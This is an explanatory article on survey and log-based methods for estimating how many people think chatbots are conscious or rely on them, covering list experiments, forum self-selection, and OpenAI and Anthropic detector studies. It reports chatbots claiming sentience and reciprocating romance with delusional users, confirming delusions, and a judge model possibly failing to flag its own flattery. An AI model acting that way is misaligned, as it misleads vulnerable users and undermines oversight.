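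*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) describes a survey that did ask for a percentage and found almost no gap. The 474 respondents, all at one liberal arts college, guessed on average that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, and 62.0% said they used it at least occasionally themselves. But the figure for their own use included occasional use and use outside schoolwork, so matching questions might have produced a bigger gap.

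A pollster could ask people how many of their friends think that a chatbot is conscious, and compare the answers with what people say about themselves. But friends can't see a belief the way a student can see ChatGPT on a classmate's screen. If believers keep quiet, their friends will underestimate how many there are, and the comparison could completely miss the bias in people's answers about themselves.

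### Privacy and gentler wording

The simplest remedy is to have people fill in a form instead of talking to an interviewer. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment during Norway's 2019 local elections in which researchers randomly assigned people to a phone or web interview. On the phone, 4.2% falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% on the web. But without an interviewer, no one can explain what "experience" means or notice that someone isn't paying attention. Most surveys about chatbot minds already use online forms, so they should avoid the part of the bias that comes from talking to an interviewer.

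When a study needs interviews, the choice of interviewer can help people answer candidly. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of shame and guilt about AI use, had fellow students interview 19 computing students, because the researchers expected participants to be more guarded with professors or graduate students. The interviewers also asked how comfortable participants would be telling various people about their AI use, rather than asking directly about particular emotions.

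A promise of anonymity is easy to make, but respondents have to believe it. Bursztyn and colleagues cite research showing that seemingly anonymous worker IDs on Mechanical Turk could be used to identify people, and that a postcode, gender and date of birth are enough to identify 87% of Americans. Stressing the promise too much can backfire by suggesting that there is something to hide. Real anonymity also prevents researchers from interviewing the same people again or comparing their answers with their chat histories.

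Researchers can also introduce a question so that either answer seems normal, for example: "Some people check most of what a chatbot tells them and others rarely do. Thinking of the last answer you used, did you check it?" Asking about one recent occasion also makes it harder for people to describe the user they would like to be. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend keeping such introductions under 25 words and leaving out words like "responsible". The evidence that they work is mixed. One study of turnout found that offering face-saving answers modestly improved accuracy, while an online survey on four sensitive subjects found no consistent effect. An introduction that makes not checking sound too normal could lead careful users to say they don't check.

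These remedies may have little to correct in an online survey. *Social Desirability Bias In Online Surveys* describes large experiments in the United States and Denmark in which researchers tried to make respondents feel observed. Some attempts succeeded, but even then respondents did not change their answers to the questions where the researchers most expected a change.

### Hiding the answer behind a coin

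Randomised response gives each respondent an excuse for saying yes. In one version, respondents flip a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully and those who get tails say yes whatever they think, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes is sincere.

Suppose 1,200 people answer "Do you think that ChatGPT is conscious?" in this way and 17% believe it is. About 600 get tails and say yes. Of the 600 who get heads, 102 say yes. The researcher subtracts the 600 yeses expected from tails from the total of 702 and divides the remaining 102 by 600, which gives 17%. The 95% margin of error is 5.6 points, compared with 2.1 for a direct question to the same number of people, because the coin adds noise.

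The method also depends on people following an odd instruction. If 60 of the 600 people who got tails refuse to say that ChatGPT is conscious because they think the claim is nonsense, the researcher gets 642 yeses and an estimate of 7%. Such refusals are plausible. In experiments that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, more than 79% of participants said they fully understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them anonymous. When researchers have checked randomised response against true records, its estimates have often been far off, and some have been below zero.

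### A list experiment, worked through

A list experiment hides the answer in a count. The researcher shows people several statements and asks how many they agree with, but not which ones. In an invented example, 600 people see these four:

- Phones are too expensive.
- I prefer paper books to e-books.
- I would like a robot vacuum cleaner.
- Email will disappear within five years.

Another 600 people, chosen at random, see the same four and a fifth, "At least one chatbot is conscious."

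| Number of statements agreed with | Four statements | Five statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 1 | 190 | 168 |
| 2 | 220 | 214 |
| 3 | 110 | 129 |
| 4 | 20 | 36 |
| 5 | – | 3 |
| Average | 1.73 | 1.90 |

Random assignment makes the two groups alike in their opinions about phones, books and so on, apart from chance differences. The fifth statement must therefore account for the extra 0.17 in the average, so an estimated 17% of people agree with it. Someone who answers "3" hasn't revealed their view of chatbots. Only the three people who answered "5" have shown that they agree with the fifth statement, and the list should include at least one statement that most people reject, to make that answer rare.

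The estimate is very imprecise. The counts in each group have a standard deviation of about 1, so the standard error of the difference is √(1/600 + 1/600), or 0.058. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 11 points, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 6% to 28%. If all 1,200 people had answered a direct question, the margin would have been about 2 points. The list experiment is so much less precise because only half of the sample sees the statement about chatbots, and because everyone's views on phones and vacuum cleaners add noise. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 17,000 people.

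A direct question can therefore be the better choice even when it is biased. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 people, the bias has to exceed 5.5 points before a list experiment can be expected to come closer to the truth. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 4 points. If a direct survey of 1,000 people finds 17% and the truth is 21%, its typical error is about 4 points, compared with about 6 for a list experiment. The bias has to be larger still, at least 16 points, for a researcher with 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it by comparing a list experiment with a direct question.

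Some designs need fewer people for the same precision. In a double list experiment, everybody answers two lists, and researchers add the sensitive statement to one of them at random. This roughly halves the variance, so the survey would need about 8,500 people instead of 17,000. Researchers can also ask the direct question first and use the list only to estimate how many of those who said no actually hold the belief.

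List experiments are especially vulnerable to careless answers. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on the shorter list and 2.5 on the longer one, so the researcher in effect counts each of them as half a believer. If 5% of attentive people believe and 12% of the sample picks at random, the estimate will be 10.4%. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies in which researchers could check a list experiment against each respondent's true record. In one, on tax evasion by Ugandan firms, about 18% of the list experiment's reports of evasion were false, compared with 5% for the direct question. Confusion may have had a similar effect there to random answers. In the other study, on voting, the list was also less accurate.

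### List experiments on AI use

Students at a Vietnamese university were much more likely to admit cheating with ChatGPT when they could do so without answering directly. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveyed 1,386 undergraduates in May 2023. Students saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true of them. A control group of 457 saw four harmless statements, such as one about having received a top mark. A second group saw the same four plus one about having cheated with ChatGPT in assignments or tests. The control group averaged 1.82 true statements and the second group 2.06, which implies that 23.7% had cheated. When asked directly, 9.6% of the control group said they had.

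The 14-point difference has a margin of error of nearly 14 points, so the true amount of concealment could be anywhere from almost nothing to 28 points. A third group saw a statement about intending to cheat with ChatGPT in future. Here the list gave 21.6% and the direct question 22.5%, so the students seem to have hidden past cheating but been open about their plans. Fear of punishment explains this better than embarrassment does. Planning to cheat is embarrassing too, but the university could hardly expel students for an intention, as it could for repeated cheating. The first difference may also have been partly luck.

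Nguyen and Goto also compared men with women and newer students with older ones, but their list experiment was too small to do this reliably. They estimate that 33% of older female students had cheated and that the figure for newer ones was 43 percentage points lower, which implies an impossible rate of about minus 10%.

A much larger study used the same method and found little sign of concealment. In July 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers on whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study on the site (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 2026). Of the 504 asked directly, 11.3% said yes. A double list experiment with the other 1,996 gave an estimate of 14.2%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

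The researchers also checked what people did, using chat histories and the dates and times of Prolific studies donated by 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They used an AI classifier to find conversations in which a worker had used ChatGPT to help answer a study that was open at the time. By this measure, 68.4% of the workers had done this at least once.

Lying need not explain the whole gap of more than fifty points. Part of it arises because all the donors were regular ChatGPT users, compared with only about 63% of the survey sample. Even if the rest of the sample had never used AI on a study, the records would suggest a share of about 43% for the survey sample, roughly four times what people reported. Forgetting could explain much of the remaining gap. The donors had completed more than 1,700 studies each on average, and only 13.5% of them had used ChatGPT on at least 2% of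 their studies. Someone who asked it one question in 2024 may not remember. Classification errors also add up over so many studies, because a single false match is enough to count a worker as a user. In a check of 100 studies, the classifier and a human coder disagreed on 12.

A list experiment can't correct for poor memory or self-deception. The small difference between 11.3% and 14.2% is evidence that workers did not mind admitting AI use to the researchers, but many could still have given a wrong answer.

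Chat logs are more useful when researchers can link them to the same people's survey answers. Voncken (2025), a master's thesis, compared surveys with ChatGPT logs without linking individuals. This kind of comparison can show that a group reports less use than its logs contain, but not who under-reported. Logs also can't show whether someone is hiding a belief, because they don't record what people believe.

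### When the method is worth using

There appear to be no published list experiments on whether people think chatbots are conscious or how dependent they feel on them, and no published comparisons of phone and web interviews on either subject. *Hidden Topics* (2026) uses list experiments, but its respondents are language models.

The likely size of the bias has to be estimated from studies of other topics. Blair and colleagues compared 264 list experiments with direct questions and found that the bias was typically under 10 points. They found almost none for racial and religious prejudice, which many people would be ashamed to admit. The 14-point bias among the Vietnamese students came from a question about an offence that could get them expelled. Saying that a chatbot is conscious risks at most some embarrassment, and an anonymous web form removes most of that, so a bias of more than about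 5 points would be surprising.

A survey also can't undercount a belief by much unless a large share of believers don't report it. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 10% of US adults said that ChatGPT was sentient. For the true figure to be 20%, half of all believers would have to have denied it or said they were not sure. A much smaller share of nonbelievers could inflate the figure by the same amount, because nonbelievers far outnumber believers. A few careless answers can inflate the estimate for a rare belief for the same reason.

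Reliance is harder to judge, because shame may depend on what the question asks people to admit. After Kenya's 2007 election, voters were about as likely to report receiving money from a politician when asked directly as in a list experiment, but they under-reported that the money had influenced their vote. Chatbot users might likewise admit freely that they asked for medical advice but be less willing to admit that they followed it without checking.

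A list experiment is worth using when the researcher expects a bias well above 5 points, can recruit several thousand attentive people, and needs only a figure for the whole group. A university that wants to know how many of its students hand in unchecked chatbot answers might meet all of these conditions. A pollster asking 1,200 people about chatbot consciousness doesn't meet them all, and would do better to ask directly on a private form.

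That pollster can still test for embarrassment by having interviewers ask a random half of the sample the question while the other half answers on a web form. With 600 people in each half, this has about an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference. It would not reveal what people hide even from a web form, but if an interviewer's presence makes no difference, embarrassment in front of others is probably not distorting the answers much.

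## Counting from forums and conversation logs

Researchers can count what people already write in online forums or to chatbots, instead of asking them questions. The writers don't know what the researcher will look for, so they can't tailor what they write to it. Forum posts are easy to collect, but nobody knows how people who post differ from those who don't. Chatbot companies have records of all their users, but they have to rely on software to find the relevant conversations. When those conversations are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false matches than real ones.

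### Who writes in

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's 100,000 users believe that it is conscious. If 5% of believers and 0.1% of other users post about it in a forum, the forum will have 50 posters who believe and 99 who don't. Believers will then make up about a third of the posters, compared with 1% of all users.

A researcher who sees only the forum cannot work backwards without knowing how much likelier believers are to post. If a third of the posters believe, the share of all users who believe could be almost anything:

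| Believers' likelihood of posting, compared with other users | Share of all users who believe |
| --- | --- |
| One-fifth as likely | 71% |
| Equally likely | 33% |
| 10 times as likely | 4.8% |
| 50 times as likely | 1.0% |
| 200 times as likely | 0.25% |

The first row is more plausible than it looks, because believers who expect ridicule may keep quiet. In principle, a survey could show which row is right by asking users whether they post in such forums. But in the example 149 users in 100,000 do, so a survey of 10,000 would find only about fifteen of them.

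Self-selection is an even bigger problem with letters to researchers. A philosopher who studies AI consciousness might get fifty emails a month from people who think their chatbot has become conscious. Each writer had to hear of the philosopher, find the address and care enough to write, so the number of emails may double after the philosopher appears on television, even if public beliefs haven't changed.

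Journalists add another round of selection, because they look for striking cases and people willing to talk. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, for example, is about ChatGPT users who experienced delusions. Such reports can show that something happens and how one case developed, but their number depends on what editors find interesting.

Researchers sometimes select extreme cases on purpose. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), every participant treated the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one participant's logs the chatbot claimed to feel emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. The participants were "delusional chatbot users" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*), so the 100% figure doesn't show how common this is among users in general. The study is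 more useful for understanding how such conversations unfold. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

### Counting posts instead of people

Most forum studies count posts, so people who post often skew the result, just as heavy users skew a count of conversations. If the 50 believers in the example write ten posts each and the other 99 posters write two each, believers write 72% of the posts.

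Moderation can also make the count too low. The moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, ban discussion of whether AI is sentient because it tends to derail conversations. A researcher who searched the forum for claims that AI is conscious would find few, even if every member believed it.

It is also hard to tell from a post whether the writer is playing a role. One member of that forum described "a little ChatGPT roleplay wedding" but wears a real ring for the chatbot and cried over OpenAI's plans to make its models feign less emotion. Coding the post as either play or belief would mean ignoring part of it.

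Chatbots write some of the posts. The same forum requires posts to be at least 95% human-written outside certain threads, but one newcomer introduced an AI partner called Rodrick and then let the chatbot write its own introduction. A program that collects posts would record Rodrick's words as the newcomer's. Chatbots readily produce text about their own consciousness. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, 31% of posts were about consciousness and the agents' own identity, according to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). If people paste such text into an ordinary forum, a researcher could mistake it for a human belief.

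The number of subscribers can't be used as the missing denominator. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) covers eleven Reddit forums, including r/AIGirlfriend and r/Christianity, with about 5.4 million subscriptions in total, but anyone who joined three of the forums is counted three times, and many subscribers may never post. The sample consists of the last 500 posts from each forum, which might cover a few days in a busy forum and many months in a quiet one, so the combined sample doesn't represent any particular population or period.

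### What studies of companion forums found

For *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues collected 1,506 posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which had more than 27,000 members. The posts date from December 2024 to August 2025. Reddit let the researchers download only the top-ranked posts, so the sample leans towards posts that members liked or found striking.

The researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, sort the posts in nineteen ways. One was how far the writer treated the AI as human:

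| Rating | Share of posts |
| --- | --- |
| Strong suspension of disbelief | 42.2% |
| Conscious role-play | 7.5% |
| Clear distinction between AI and human | 1.9% |
| AI treated as fully human | 1.3% |

The remaining posts had other ratings or did not reveal enough to rate. "Suspension of disbelief" is what an audience does at the theatre, so the 42.2% is not the share of members who believe their partner has a mind. When the researchers had a second model, GPT-5-nano, repeat the sorting, its ratings agreed only moderately with the first model's (an average correlation of 0.52 for questions with a single answer). The 1.3% amounts to about twenty posts, and with that much disagreement, a different model could easily have found ten or forty.

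The paper's overview also describes 72.1% of users as single, but the detailed results show that this category includes posts whose writers never mentioned a human partner. A married man who posted a picture of his AI girlfriend without mentioning his wife would count as single.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues limit their conclusions to popular posts in this one community and warn that it may not represent AI relationships more broadly. They do not claim to have measured how common such relationships are. Their finding that 25.4% of posts described a clear net benefit from the relationship and 3.0% a net harm may not generalize either, because the forum welcomes positive stories and disappointed users may have left. Members mention ChatGPT far more often than the companion app Replika (36.7% of posts against 1.6%), but this may only be because Replika users have their own forum.

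In a broader study, *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used several language models to code 5,504 posts from eight companion forums. Only 45% of the posts were about the user's relationship with their own bot, even though the search terms favoured words about relationships and attachment. A researcher who treated every poster as someone in such a relationship would have been wrong about more than half of the posts. Of the posts about bots in general, 85% contained no language about the user's emotions, compared with 33% of posts about the user's own bot.

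### What forums are good for

Forums can reveal kinds of belief that a survey writer would not have thought of. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him." Another regularly questions a companion called Wren about its code, and says the answers have only strengthened the member's feelings. A third thinks her companion has to choose, in every conversation, between being Claude and being her husband Aiden. This belief credits the companion with a will, but not obviously with feelings. A pollster who had read these posts would ask about love, choice and experience separately.

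Such posts may also be franker than survey answers because Reddit users write under pseudonyms. They can also record reactions as they happen, whereas a survey months later has to rely on memory. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, members described their grief at the time, and one reported taking on thirteen-hour shifts to pay for access to the old model.

Forums are therefore best used at the start of a study. A researcher can collect the different things people say there, turn them into answer options for a survey, keeping the posters' own words, and give the survey to a representative sample.

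### OpenAI's estimates

Company logs have the denominator that forums lack. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for two patterns relevant here:

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

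Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people. By the same calculation, 0.15% is 1.2 million, more than forty times the membership of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. In that forum, 9.5% of posts mentioned emotional dependency or addiction, about sixty times OpenAI's 0.15%. Both percentages could be accurate, since people join the forum because they have an AI partner.

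Believing that ChatGPT is conscious would not by itself put a user in either of OpenAI's categories. The company's guide to emotional reliance describes an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Someone with a full social life who calmly thinks that ChatGPT has feelings would not fit that description. OpenAI's example of a delusional conversation involves a user who thinks aircraft are stealing their thoughts, which is not a belief about ChatGPT's mind. Neither category would include an accountant who copies tax advice from ChatGPT without checking it.

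To detect cases, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of the signs, had outside mental health experts review them, and used an automated system to flag conversations. The company gives no error rates for this system, but warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that small differences in measurement can greatly affect estimates of such rare events. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Identifying troubled users is a different task, but experts would probably disagree about borderline cases there too.

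The weekly figures can't be converted into yearly ones without knowing how many people are counted in more than one week. The yearly share of users showing signs of attachment would be 0.15% if they were the same people every week, and 52 times as high, or 7.8%, if they were different people each week. The actual share must lie between the two, and is probably much nearer the lower figure if attachments last for months.

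### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, or to make value judgements or take actions that don't reflect their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a single conversation seldom shows whether the harm occurred.

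A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on several scales. Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases as shares of all conversations:

| Scale | What a severe case looks like | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion potential | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
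| Attachment | The user's identity is bound up with Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot get through the day without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |

The first scale mainly measures what Claude does, so it is not a count of deluded users. Its instructions also exclude knowing role-play. The third scale sets such a high bar for reliance that someone who hands in unchecked homework every day would not reach it.

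As in surveys, the results depend heavily on the cut-off. Severe attachment appeared in about 0.08% of conversations. Including moderate cases, such as a user who tells Claude that it understands them better than anyone, raises the share to about 0.28%, and also including mild cases, such as a pleasant routine, raises it to about 0.9%.

The overall rate also depends on what people talk about. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. An app that people use mainly for companionship could have a far higher overall rate even if its users behaved just like Claude's on each topic.

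Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers measured this trend in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. This sample is self-selected, as forum posts are. The researchers acknowledge that the increase could come from a change in who gives feedback, or from users becoming more open about their problems.

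### How a good detector can give a bad estimate

Companies need automated detectors because people can't read enough conversations. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with disturbing messages.

Suppose a pattern occurs in 0.1% of conversations, and a detector catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest. In a million conversations:

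| | Real cases | Other conversations | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 |

The company would report a rate of 0.59%, almost six times the true rate, and only 15% of the flagged conversations would be real cases. False alarms outnumber real cases here, just as careless answers outnumber sincere reports of a rare belief in a survey.

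If the company knows both error rates, it can correct the estimate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the reported rate and dividing by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Here that gives (0.5895 − 0.5) / (90 − 0.5) = 0.001, or 0.1%. But a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the company thought the false-alarm rate was 0.55% instead of 0.5%, it would get 0.04%, less than half the true rate. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to read about 76,000 ordinary conversations.

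Checking the flagged conversations takes much less work. Reading a random 400 of them would show that about 15% are real cases, give or take 3.5 points. Multiplying 15% by the reported 0.59% gives 0.09%, close to the true rate. The number of cases the detector missed would still be unknown, and finding them among the unflagged conversations takes as much work as before.

The 0.5% false-alarm rate in this example is too high to have produced the published figures directly. If OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users its system flagged, it wrongly flagged at most about 0.07% of users. But even a false-alarm rate of 0.035% would mean half of the flagged users were false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

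Anthropic's researchers published a small check of their detector, in which one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Errors of one level can still distort the estimated rates when one level is much more common than the next. Suppose 0.20% of conversations show moderate reliance and 0.04% show severe reliance, close to the published rates, and the model confuses the two levels one time in ten. It would miss a tenth of the severe cases but also count a tenth of the moderate ones as severe, so it would report 0.056% as severe, which is 40% too high. Fifty conversations are too few to detect an error of that size.

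The scale for treating Claude as an authority wrongly flagged computer code containing the comment "Problem solved, my master", as well as users who had ordered Claude to call *them* master. The first screening, done by a small model, also missed some cases. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded 12% of those rated moderate or severe on any scale.

### From conversations to people

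Sharma and colleagues did not link conversations to users, so their figures are not shares of people. Suppose a pattern appears in one conversation in 1,000 and every user has 200 conversations a year. If the cases fall at random, the chance that a given user has at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%. If the same users have the pattern again and again, the share is far lower:

| Affected conversations per affected user, out of 200 | Share of users affected |
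| --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.2% |
| 200 | 0.1% |

Severe dependency is probably near the bottom of this table, since someone who cannot get through the day without Claude is likely to show it more than once. Accepting a single bad answer without checking it is probably nearer the top, since anybody could do it.

Long conversations can also make the share of conversations that show dependence lower than the share of users who are dependent, even among people who use Claude equally often. Some of the dependent users in Anthropic's data exchanged more than 300 messages with Claude in one conversation. Such a user might stay in the same conversation for weeks and be counted once, while a programmer who opens a new one for every question might be counted thirty times.

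OpenAI avoids most of this by reporting users as well as messages. Its two figures for attachment also give a rough idea of how concentrated the signs are. If the attached users send as many messages as everyone else, 20% of their messages must show signs of attachment to produce the overall 0.03%. If they send five times as many, 4% must. However, false alarms add up across a user's conversations, as in the study of Prolific workers' chat histories. If each conversation has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, about 1% of users who have twenty conversations a week would be wrongly flagged at least once that week. Requiring signs in several conversations would remove most of these errors but miss people who show them in only one.

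### What the logs leave out

Logs don't record beliefs, and someone who is certain that Claude is conscious may use it only for spreadsheets. Neither company's study counts users who think the chatbot is conscious. The closest figure is about fifty conversations in Anthropic's data in which users seemed to have adopted and acted on false or far-fetched beliefs. The themes included AI consciousness, surveillance plots and aliens, and the researchers don't give a separate number for AI consciousness.

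Conversations also usually end before the user checks or acts on the answer. A parent who asks for the right dose of a medicine may then read the label, call a pharmacist or just give the dose. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had acted on a distorted belief, or plainly taken it on, in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had taken an action at odds with their own values in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably underestimates, because the evidence appears only if the user mentions it in the same conversation. Someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote has no particular reason to go back and tell Claude. Counts from logs can also be too high, since a user who replies "perfect, I'll send this" may rewrite the message before sending it.

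### Should anyone trust the companies' figures?

The companies have a stake in the results. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, where figures on distressed users could matter. The company had published its estimates of distressed users in an announcement that a new model gave undesirable replies 65% to 80% less often. Anthropic used one of its Claude models to judge conversations with Claude, so if Claude fails to recognize some kind of flattery, it may both produce that flattery and fail to flag it.

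Companies also decide what to release. Faisal (2026) reports in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* that an employee gave The New York Times a document showing that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI had not published the figure, though it would help in estimating how many people rely on ChatGPT for personal decisions.

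The published numbers are still worth taking seriously. Companies can observe every user of their chatbots, which outside researchers can't, and logs don't depend on people's memory or willingness to take part. OpenAI probably wasn't trying to play down emotional attachment, since it published a figure that amounts to more than a million people a week. The figure could still be wrong, most likely because the detector is imperfect, and outsiders could check this if OpenAI released its error rates. Sharma and colleagues have published their full rating instructions, so other researchers can apply them to conversations that users donate.

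Outside researchers have begun to get some access to conversation logs. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) describes, three research groups designed their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each, from April and May 2026. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not stop the groups from publishing inconvenient findings. One group, at Stanford, found that people delegated consequential tasks, those that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction themselves, and they usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. This suggests that people often use Claude for high-stakes tasks but don't often copy its output blindly, although someone can rewrite a legal letter in their own style without checking the law in it.

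The pilot did not let outsiders check the detector. The groups received descriptions of categories and the number of conversations in each, but not the conversations. Claude sorted the conversations by answering the researchers' questions, and a badly worded question could produce misleading categories without anyone noticing. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked well there still produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

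A company could learn much more by surveying random samples of flagged and unflagged users and asking both groups whether the chatbot has experiences. In an invented example, the detector flags 0.1% of users, and 40% of them say yes, compared with 3% of everyone else. Flagged users would then make up only about 1.3% of all those who would say yes, so a count based on the logs alone would miss almost everyone who thinks the chatbot is conscious.

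## Asking people how far they rely on chatbots

Pollsters ask about reliance in many ways, and the same people give very different figures depending on the question. In January 2025, researchers at Elon University in North Carolina surveyed 500 US adults who used large language models. Their answers, in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), included these:

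| Question | Answers counted | Share of users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How satisfied are you with the models' accuracy? | "Very" or "somewhat" | 70% |
| Have you ever felt lazy, or that you were "taking a too-easy shortcut"? | Yes | 50% |
| How much do you rely on the models for things that are important to you? | "A lot" or "some" | 38% |
| Have you ever felt you were "becoming too dependent" on the model for answers? | Yes | 33% |
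| Have you ever made a significant mistake because you relied on wrong information? | Yes | 23% |

None of these figures measures uncritical reliance, though a journalist could present any of them as the share of users who rely on AI. Someone can rely on a chatbot for important things and check every answer, or be satisfied with its accuracy because they have checked it often. Someone who feels lazy for using a chatbot may have used it only to shorten an email.

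### Feeling too dependent

The 33% who had felt too dependent includes people who rarely felt that way. Multiplying by the 52% of adults who used language models at the time gives the share of all adults at each cut-off:

| How often they had felt too dependent | Share of users | Share of all adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ever | 33% | 17% |
| At least sometimes | 16% | 8% |
| A lot of times | 4% | 2% |

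In May 2026, Rainie and Anderson found that 39% of users said they were growing overly dependent, and 51% said they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts "at least some of the time". If that phrase excludes people who said "not very often", both feelings have become far more common since 2025, when the matching figures were 16% and 26%. If it includes them, the 2025 figures were 33% and 50%, so the results have changed little. The second reading seems more likely because the 2026 results are so close to those totals. On that reading, the six-point rise in the share who felt they were growing overly dependent could be due to chance, since only 261 people answered the question in 2025 and the margin of error was seven points.

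The word "too" also makes the answers depend on how much reliance each person thinks is acceptable. A student who worries about losing the ability to write may say yes after using a chatbot twice, while a manager who lets it make every decision and is very happy with the results may say no. In the 2026 poll, only 8% of users said that AI had worsened their critical thinking, and 42% said it had improved it. So most of the 39% who felt overly dependent on AI for answers did not think their critical thinking had worsened.

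Surveys can also measure another kind of dependence by asking what people can do without AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, an international study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that about two in five employees sometimes or often felt unable to complete their work without AI. This doesn't show that they rely on it uncritically, since a translator whose employer has doubled the workload on the assumption that everyone uses AI could feel the same way and still check every sentence.

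### How many people are users

If 39% of users feel overly dependent and 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week, then about 25% of adults feel overly dependent, but only if both percentages refer to the same users. Of the 1,505 people Rainie and Anderson surveyed, 1,163 (77%) were users. This raw share can differ from the weighted 65% because the researchers deliberately recruited extra people from some group (an oversample). But if the 1,163 also include people who had not used a model that week, the 39% applies to a larger group than the 65% of adults. If that group were 77% of adults, about 30% of adults would feel overly dependent.

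The weekly figure of 65% is puzzling because it is higher than the 49% in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which covers everyone who ever uses a chatbot, including weekly users. Growth cannot explain much of the gap. Pew's figure rose by 16 points in the eighteen months to February 2026, and at that pace it would have gained about three more points by May.

Both polls also recorded which products people use. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these in its question-by-question results:

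| Product | Elon, May 2026: used in the past week | Pew, February 2026: ever use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 43% | 44% |
| Gemini | 38% | 24% |
| Copilot | 19% | 17% |
| Meta AI | 13% | 14% |
| Claude | 9% | 6% |
| Grok | 7% | 8% |

The two polls have nearly the same figures for most products but differ by 14 points on Gemini, probably because Google uses Gemini in its search engine as well as in a chatbot. Someone who has read an AI summary above their search results could reasonably tell one pollster that they used Gemini last week and tell another that they never use "an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot". In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read such summaries, and 66% said they interacted with some kind of AI at least several times a week, but only 34% used a chatbot that often.

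The polls differed similarly a year earlier. In January 2025, the Elon researchers found that 52% of adults used language models, while Pew had found in August 2024 that 33% used chatbots. Yet the Elon results imply that about 37% of adults used ChatGPT, close to the 34% Pew found in early 2025. The two samples therefore seem to contain similar shares of ChatGPT users, and the polls differ mainly in who else they count. The samples may still differ in other ways, and the 2026 ChatGPT figures match less closely than they appear to, because Elon's covers a single week and Pew's covers any use at all.

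Broader questions produce still higher figures. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 21% of adults in June and July 2026 said they had not used or interacted with AI in the past month. In February, according to YouGov (2026), 63% of Americans had used AI but 23% used it regularly.

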